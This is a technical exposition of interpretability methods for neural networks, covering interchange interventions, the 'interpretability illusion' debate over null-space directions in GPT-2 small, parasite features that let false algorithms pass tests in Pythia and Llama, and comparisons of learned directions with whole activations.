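Luo and colleagues designed the method for steering. Using it to test an algorithm would raise another problem, because a corrected state no longer holds exactly the value that the researcher copied from the source, and a change in the output could come from the correction. Applying the same correction to the base state without copying anything would show how much the correction alone changes the output, though the correction might act differently on a patched state.

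## Can a false abstraction pass restricted tests?

An intervention can leave the network in an ordinary state and still support a false claim about what the network computes. Sutter and colleagues proved that this can happen when the alignment map is allowed to be any invertible function. Linear maps, the usual safeguard, can also support false claims, and in some cases a rotation is enough to do so.

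### Two directions that do nothing separately

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how to build a misleading intervention from two directions in the hidden state. A causally disconnected direction takes different values on different inputs but has no effect on the later layers. A dormant direction has the same value on every input, but changing that value would affect the output. Copying the coordinate along either direction from a source run doesn't change the output, but copying the coordinate along the diagonal between them can.

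Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. Its hidden state is (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2·h2 + h3. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries x. Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and we copy only the hidden state's coordinate along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the source run to the base run.

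1. The base's hidden state is (1, 0, 1) and the source's is (5, 0, 5).
2. Their coordinates along the diagonal are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so we have to add 4/√2 in that direction.
3. This adds (2, 2, 0) to the base's hidden state, which becomes (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

The output is now the source's number, although the third unit still holds the base's 1. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%. The alignment map is a rotation, and all the values come from actual runs. The algorithm "copy x" describes this network correctly, but the claim that the network carries x along the diagonal is false.

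### The illusion in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task of identifying indirect objects. For example, the model should continue "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers that use this signal to predict a name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

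They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for this position variable inside the feed-forward layer and another in the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs that later layers take as input. The source sentence was the base sentence with the two names in the opposite order, so a successful copy should make the model prefer "John".

A matrix reduces the feed-forward layer's 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. These dimensions form the matrix's null space. Any direction can be split into a part inside the null space and a remainder that can affect the output. In the residual stream, every direction can affect at least one later head, so the researchers instead used the null space of three heads known to copy the name.

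The table shows how much each copy reduced the model's log-odds for the right name, as a percentage of the original log-odds. At 100%, the two names are equally likely. The figures in brackets are the percentages of cases in which the model switched to the other name.

| Copied from the source | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8 (0.0) | 123.6 (54.8) |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7 (4.2) | 140.7 (74.8) |
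| That direction without its null part | 13.5 (0.2) | 127.5 (63.1) |
| Only its null part | 0 (0.0) | 13.9 (0.4) |

Copying only the direction in the feed-forward layer reduces the log-odds by nearly half, but most of this effect disappears when the direction's null part is removed, even though the null part has no effect by itself. Copying the whole layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. We would expect these results from a disconnected direction joined to a dormant one. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect without its null part, and Makelov and colleagues present it as a faithful representation of the variable.

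Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. The researchers also replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the search doesn't depend on anything this layer learned in training. The researchers expect such directions in most feed-forward layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream, because the layer's input usually already separates the two cases and its output matrix can usually write in nearly any direction.

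### Is it wrong to use the null space?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Earlier layers produce variation in many directions, and later layers need not use all of them. A faithful representation can therefore have a large component in the null space, which later layers ignore. They conclude that using the null space does not by itself make an explanation unfaithful.

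To support this, they test the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the number, by removing the null part of its direction. A change has no effect on the output if it is at right angles to (0, 2, 1). The direction (0, 0, 1) therefore splits into a null part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With base 1 and source 5, copying along the full direction gives 5, while copying along only the remainder gives 1.8. The output rises by 0.8 instead of 4, which is 20% of the full effect, so the test would wrongly reject the third unit.

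This figure depends on leaving the remainder at its length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues instead copy along the line that the remainder spans, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but a direct calculation gives the opposite result. The rescaled remainder moves the hidden state by (0, 1.6, 0.8), which raises the output by 2·1.6 + 0.8 = 4. This is the full effect, so the third unit passes.

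The misleading diagonal also passes, because its remainder points along (0, 2, 1) too. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect and looks better than the genuine carrier. So the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. This supports the general point of the reply, but not the claim that the original test rejects the third unit. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the remainder can point in many directions.

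Wu and colleagues also describe the copying network another way. If we rotate the first two units by 45 degrees, the output becomes x − x + x, with one term from each of three routes. Normally the first two terms cancel and the third remains. If we replace the first x with the source's number, the other two terms cancel and the output is the source's number. On this view, the diagonal does carry x, but another route normally cancels its effect.

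Makelov and colleagues had considered this possibility for GPT-2 and thought it unlikely. It would require nearly exact cancellation in every feed-forward layer where such a direction exists, and it doesn't explain why random weights work. Their view seems the better one for GPT-2. For the copying network, both descriptions are correct, and preferring the original units is a matter of convention, as the illusion paper concedes.

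The GPT-2 result is also a weaker example of a false abstraction passing a test than it first appears. The direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find the variable. They note that reducing a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the log-odds without changing the answer. In their own experiments, the residual stream reached an IIA of about 70% and the feed-forward layer about 4%. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a signal, and that three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer. But a researcher who used IIA would have rejected this direction.

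Intervening on directions in a larger model did change its answers, for instance making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was found using a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. Such a result supports only the uninteresting algorithm "give the source's answer". Geiger co-wrote both this reply and the conference version of the original paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

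### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* uses the input-restricted definition of abstraction. It describes false abstractions that can score highly without relying on a null space.

The algorithm computes a two-valued variable from the input, then uses it to determine the output. The construction requires two directions in the network's hidden state. A discriminative direction separates inputs by the variable's value, and a steering direction changes the output as the variable should. These directions are causally independent in the network. A parasite feature is a coordinate that joins them, so that a difference along the discriminative direction causes movement along the steering direction.

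Let d be a hidden state's position along the discriminative direction and s its position along the steering direction. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. **Steerability.** There is a threshold S > 0 such that the output matches one value of the variable whenever s is above S, and the other value whenever s is below −S.
2. **Discrimination.** There is a threshold D > 0 such that d is above D for every input with one value and below −D for every input with the other.
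3. **Sufficient separation.** The two directions are not parallel, and gap/spread > (max + S)/(2D).

Here "gap" is the smallest distance, over all inputs, between the size of s and the threshold S, and "max" is the largest size of s on any input. "Spread" is the largest difference in d between two inputs with the same value of the variable. If these conditions hold, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under some invertible linear map.

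To prove this, the researchers construct a map for which copying one coordinate moves s by k times the difference in d between source and base. They then have to choose a suitable k:

- If the source and base have different values of the variable, d differs by more than 2D. The move is large enough to cross the threshold from any starting point if k is above (max + S)/(2D).
- If they have the same value, d differs by at most the spread. The move is too small to cross the threshold if k is below gap/spread.

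The third assumption guarantees that some value of k lies between these limits. The argument holds even if the network itself does not connect the two directions.

The proof also requires that the network give the algorithm's answer without an intervention, a condition the paper does not list. When source and base have the same value, the proof shows only that the intervention leaves the network's output unchanged, so the output matches the algorithm's only if it already did before the intervention.

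A rotation can't amplify a difference, so the rotation version of the theorem needs stronger assumptions. The main one is that D exceeds max + S, so the inputs differ more along the discriminative direction than the intervention has to move them along the steering direction.

### A noun's gender that controls a verb

A constructed hidden state with two entries shows the mechanism. The first, u, is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The second, w, determines the verb, which is singular if w is negative and plural if w is positive. All the test sentences have singular subjects, such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", so w is always −1.

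The false algorithm "use a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one" can be tested with the coordinates z1 = u and z2 = w − u. This linear map is invertible, since u = z1 and w = z1 + z2. For the masculine base, z1 = −1 and z2 = 0. If we copy z1 = +1 from the feminine source and keep z2 = 0, then u = +1 and w = +1, so the verb becomes plural. We copied only the subject's gender, but keeping w − u fixed changed the number as well.

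| Base | Source | (u, w) before | (u, w) after | Verb | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine | masculine | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | singular | singular |
| masculine | feminine | (−1, −1) | (+1, +1) | plural | plural |
| feminine | masculine | (+1, −1) | (−1, −3) | singular | singular |
| feminine | feminine | (+1, −1) | (+1, −1) | singular | plural |

The state (+1, +1) never occurs on the test sentences, but we would expect it from "The women next to the counter". A rule that allows only natural states would therefore not block this intervention if the inputs include plural subjects. The network then processes an ordinary state normally, and the only error is the claim that gender produced it.

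The last row shows that the algorithm fails the complete test. Copying a feminine value into a feminine sentence changes nothing, so the verb stays singular under any alignment map. Input-restricted abstraction, applied strictly, would rule out this algorithm because its output differs from the network's even without an intervention. A researcher who tested only pairs with different genders would miss this and record a perfect score.

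With the map limited to rotations, we could copy the coordinate along the diagonal between u and w, but this moves the masculine state only to (0, 0), on the boundary between singular and plural. A feature that varies more is easier to misuse. If the network encoded gender as ±3, the same copy would move (−3, −1) to (0, 2), which gives a plural verb, while copying in the opposite direction would leave the verb singular.

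*Parasite Features* reports this experiment on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The researchers trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. Each map is a rotation followed by an invertible linear change to two coordinates, one of which the intervention copies. When the genders matched, the maps were trained to produce no change, which avoids the problem in the last row. With the learned maps, copying from a feminine subject strongly shifted the model's preference towards a plural verb, and did so more consistently than with rotations alone.

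Other models gave similar results. In Qwen2-1.5B, the new map shifted the odds between the two verb forms by a factor of about 17 at its best layer, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, both kinds of map reached a factor of about 12, so the new map's extra flexibility made no difference.

Testing on new words doesn't prevent the error. In another experiment, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the overall sentiment. They trained a map so that the kind of noun, entertainment or food, would control the answer, although only the adjectives should matter. On nouns and adjectives not used in training, copying between nouns of different kinds shifted the odds between "positive" and "negative" by a factor of about 37. But copying between nouns of the same kind also had some effect, so this map would not pass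 an exact test either.

### A carry that the network has already added

A proposed carry variable for addition is more troubling, because a researcher might find it plausible. To add 27 and 64, we add 7 and 4, write 1 and carry 1 to the tens, which gives 91. Adding 18 and 11 requires no carry. If we copy "no carry" from that problem into 27 + 64, the algorithm predicts 81.

Another constructed network shows how such a variable can pass when it is false. Suppose the hidden state at some layer is (u, t), where u is 1 if the problem involved a carry and 0 otherwise, and t is the finished sum. The remaining layers output t and ignore u, so the claim that they still have to add the carry is false. But we can choose the coordinates z1 = u and z2 = t − 10u.

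For 27 + 64, the hidden state is (1, 91), so z1 = 1 and z2 = 81. Copying z1 = 0 from 18 + 11 changes the hidden state to (0, 81), and the network outputs 81. In general, the copy changes the output by ten times the difference between the two carries, exactly as in the algorithm. The network also gives the right sum without an intervention, so the false claim passes every interchange intervention on the carry. The complete hidden state is also natural here, since 50 + 31 produces (0, 81).

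*Parasite Features* reports a similar case in Llama 3.1 8B, which solves over 99% of such problems. The carry variable had been proposed in an earlier benchmark but was not found using rotations. With the slightly more flexible maps, trained on 34,400 pairs, the copied coordinate accurately controlled the tens digit on new problems, with the strongest effect at layer 20.

The rotation-based carry search in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* also failed, even on the problems used to choose the intervention. The success in Llama might suggest that the search failed only because rotations were too restrictive.

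To check this, the researchers kept the layer and the setup but trained maps to make the carry change the sum by a different number n, from 1 to 9. For example, n = 3 corresponds to an algorithm that computes the sum minus 3 whenever there is a carry, then adds the 3 back. In the constructed network, we would only have to set z2 = t − 3u. Llama's behavior matched these absurd algorithms too, with an accuracy of at least 96.6% for every n.

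These controls are the strongest evidence against the carry result. If the same search succeeds for 3 and 7, its success for 10 gives almost no reason to believe in the carry. The version with 10 could still be true, since a real carry could exist alongside directions that allow the other changes.

### Mapping the space around the prompts

To see what the two special coordinates do over their whole range, the researchers also moved test prompts to evenly spaced points on the plane they define and recorded how the output changed at each point. This sweep goes beyond the restricted test because it uses many arbitrary values.

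For both the gender and carry maps, ordinary prompts form two clusters in a region where the output doesn't change. The clusters are separated along one diagonal of the plane, and the output changes only along the other diagonal, outside the clusters. The constructed gender example has the same structure, with its two kinds of prompt at (−1, −1) and (+1, −1). Both are on the singular side and differ only in a direction that doesn't affect the verb.

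As a control, the researchers trained a map on a genuine relation, in which the subject's number determines the verb's number. Singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. This shows that the method doesn't make every feature look parasitic, but one control isn't enough to estimate how often the method is right.

An input-restricted intervention can reveal part of this pattern. If we copy both u and w from a feminine sentence into a masculine one, the state becomes (+1, −1) and the verb stays singular. The false effect appears only when we copy z1 without z2. Likewise, moving a problem between the two clusters in Llama leaves its answer unchanged. If Llama took its carry from this plane, the move should make the tens digit wrong. Copying the two coordinates together would test this with values from actual runs.

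The researchers also removed the plane from Llama's residual stream at layer 20 by setting both coordinates to zero. Accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model. Removing random planes of the same size left it at 99.12% ± 0.13. The plane they found may matter slightly more than a random one, but the model doesn't depend on it for most of its answers.

*Parasite Features* acknowledges that other components could compensate for the missing plane, in which case the model might normally use the plane. This is a serious objection to the removal experiment, especially since setting values to zero can activate backup components. It is less convincing against the evidence as a whole, because backup components don't explain why the same method can change sums by 3 or 7, or why ordinary prompts all lie where the output doesn't change.

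The removal also tests only one plane at one layer. Llama could have used a carry earlier and finished the addition before layer 20, as in the constructed network, or it could store a carry non-linearly. The results are evidence against the variable that the search found, but they don't show whether the model computes a carry somewhere else.

### Comparing a part with the whole

Researchers can also compare the effect of a learned direction with the effect of copying the entire activation at the same place. Copying the entire activation requires no training and uses only values from actual runs. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why copying part of an activation can have a larger effect than copying all of it.

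Let Δ be the difference between the source's activation and the base's, and let g be the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each coordinate. For small changes, copying everything changes the output by g·Δ, and copying only the coordinate along a direction v of length 1 changes it by (g·v)(v·Δ). The effects of copying perpendicular parts of Δ add up to the effect of copying all of it, so copying one part can change the output more than copying everything only if copying the rest changes it in the opposite direction.

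Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). Copying everything has an effect of 1. Copying only along the direction halfway between Δ and g has an effect of 1.207, and the rest contributes −0.207. If g is (0, 1) instead, copying everything has no effect, but copying only along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This second case has the same form as the disconnected and dormant pair.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared learned directions with whole activations at 18,221 places in six small language models. At 16,489 of them, the direction found by distributed alignment search with its usual training loss had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation. At 8,800 of these, the direction also had significantly higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), so a learned direction can exceed the whole activation in accuracy as well as log-odds.

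In one film review, copying the whole activation at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced 9% of the change produced by replacing the entire input, while copying only the learned direction produced 86%. Most of this disappeared when the researchers held the later attention patterns fixed, so the direction worked mainly by changing how much attention later positions paid to the verb. Across the models, most of the excess over the whole activation's effect disappeared when the researchers trained directions to match that effect instead of maximising the probability of the source's answer.

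This comparison would reveal the problem in the gender example, because copying the entire feminine state leaves the verb singular. But it can't settle every case. In the copying network, the misleading diagonal has the same effect as the whole hidden state. In GPT-2 small, the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than the whole residual state (140.7% versus 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz say that their check measures the size of an effect, not whether a direction represents the variable.

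It is also harder to use when the source differs from the base in more than the variable being tested. In the carry example, copying Llama's whole state from 18 + 11 should give 29, but we can't infer from this whether copying the carry alone should give 81.

### When are two directions independent?

A coordinate counts as a parasite feature only if its two directions are "causally independent", a term *Parasite Features* uses informally. It suggests two conditions, either of which should normally be enough for independence. The first is that the directions concern unrelated features of the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The second is that they don't interact inside the network, so moving along the discriminative direction doesn't change where the steering direction takes effect.

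Gender and number in English clearly meet the condition about training data. A carry and an increase of ten do not, because they are related in arithmetic and a good model might well connect them. The claim that the carry feature is parasitic therefore rests on the experiments with other numbers, the sweep and the removal. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because a researcher must know something about the network's mechanism to establish that two directions are independent, and the original test was supposed to reveal that mechanism.

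Perpendicular directions are only weak evidence of independence, because an invertible linear map can change the angle between them. In the gender example, the directions along which u and w increase are perpendicular in the original coordinates but not in z1 and z2. The sweep is more useful for checking whether ordinary prompts already lie in the regions that produce the matching outputs, because the answer doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

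On Geiger, Harding and Icard's permissive view, the carry map is a valid way to control Llama whether or not the directions are independent. The remaining question is whether the algorithm helps us predict what the model does in new situations. The gender algorithm fails this test because it predicts a plural verb after "The woman next to the counter". The carry algorithm is harder to judge this way because the versions with 3 and with 10 both give the right sum for every problem.
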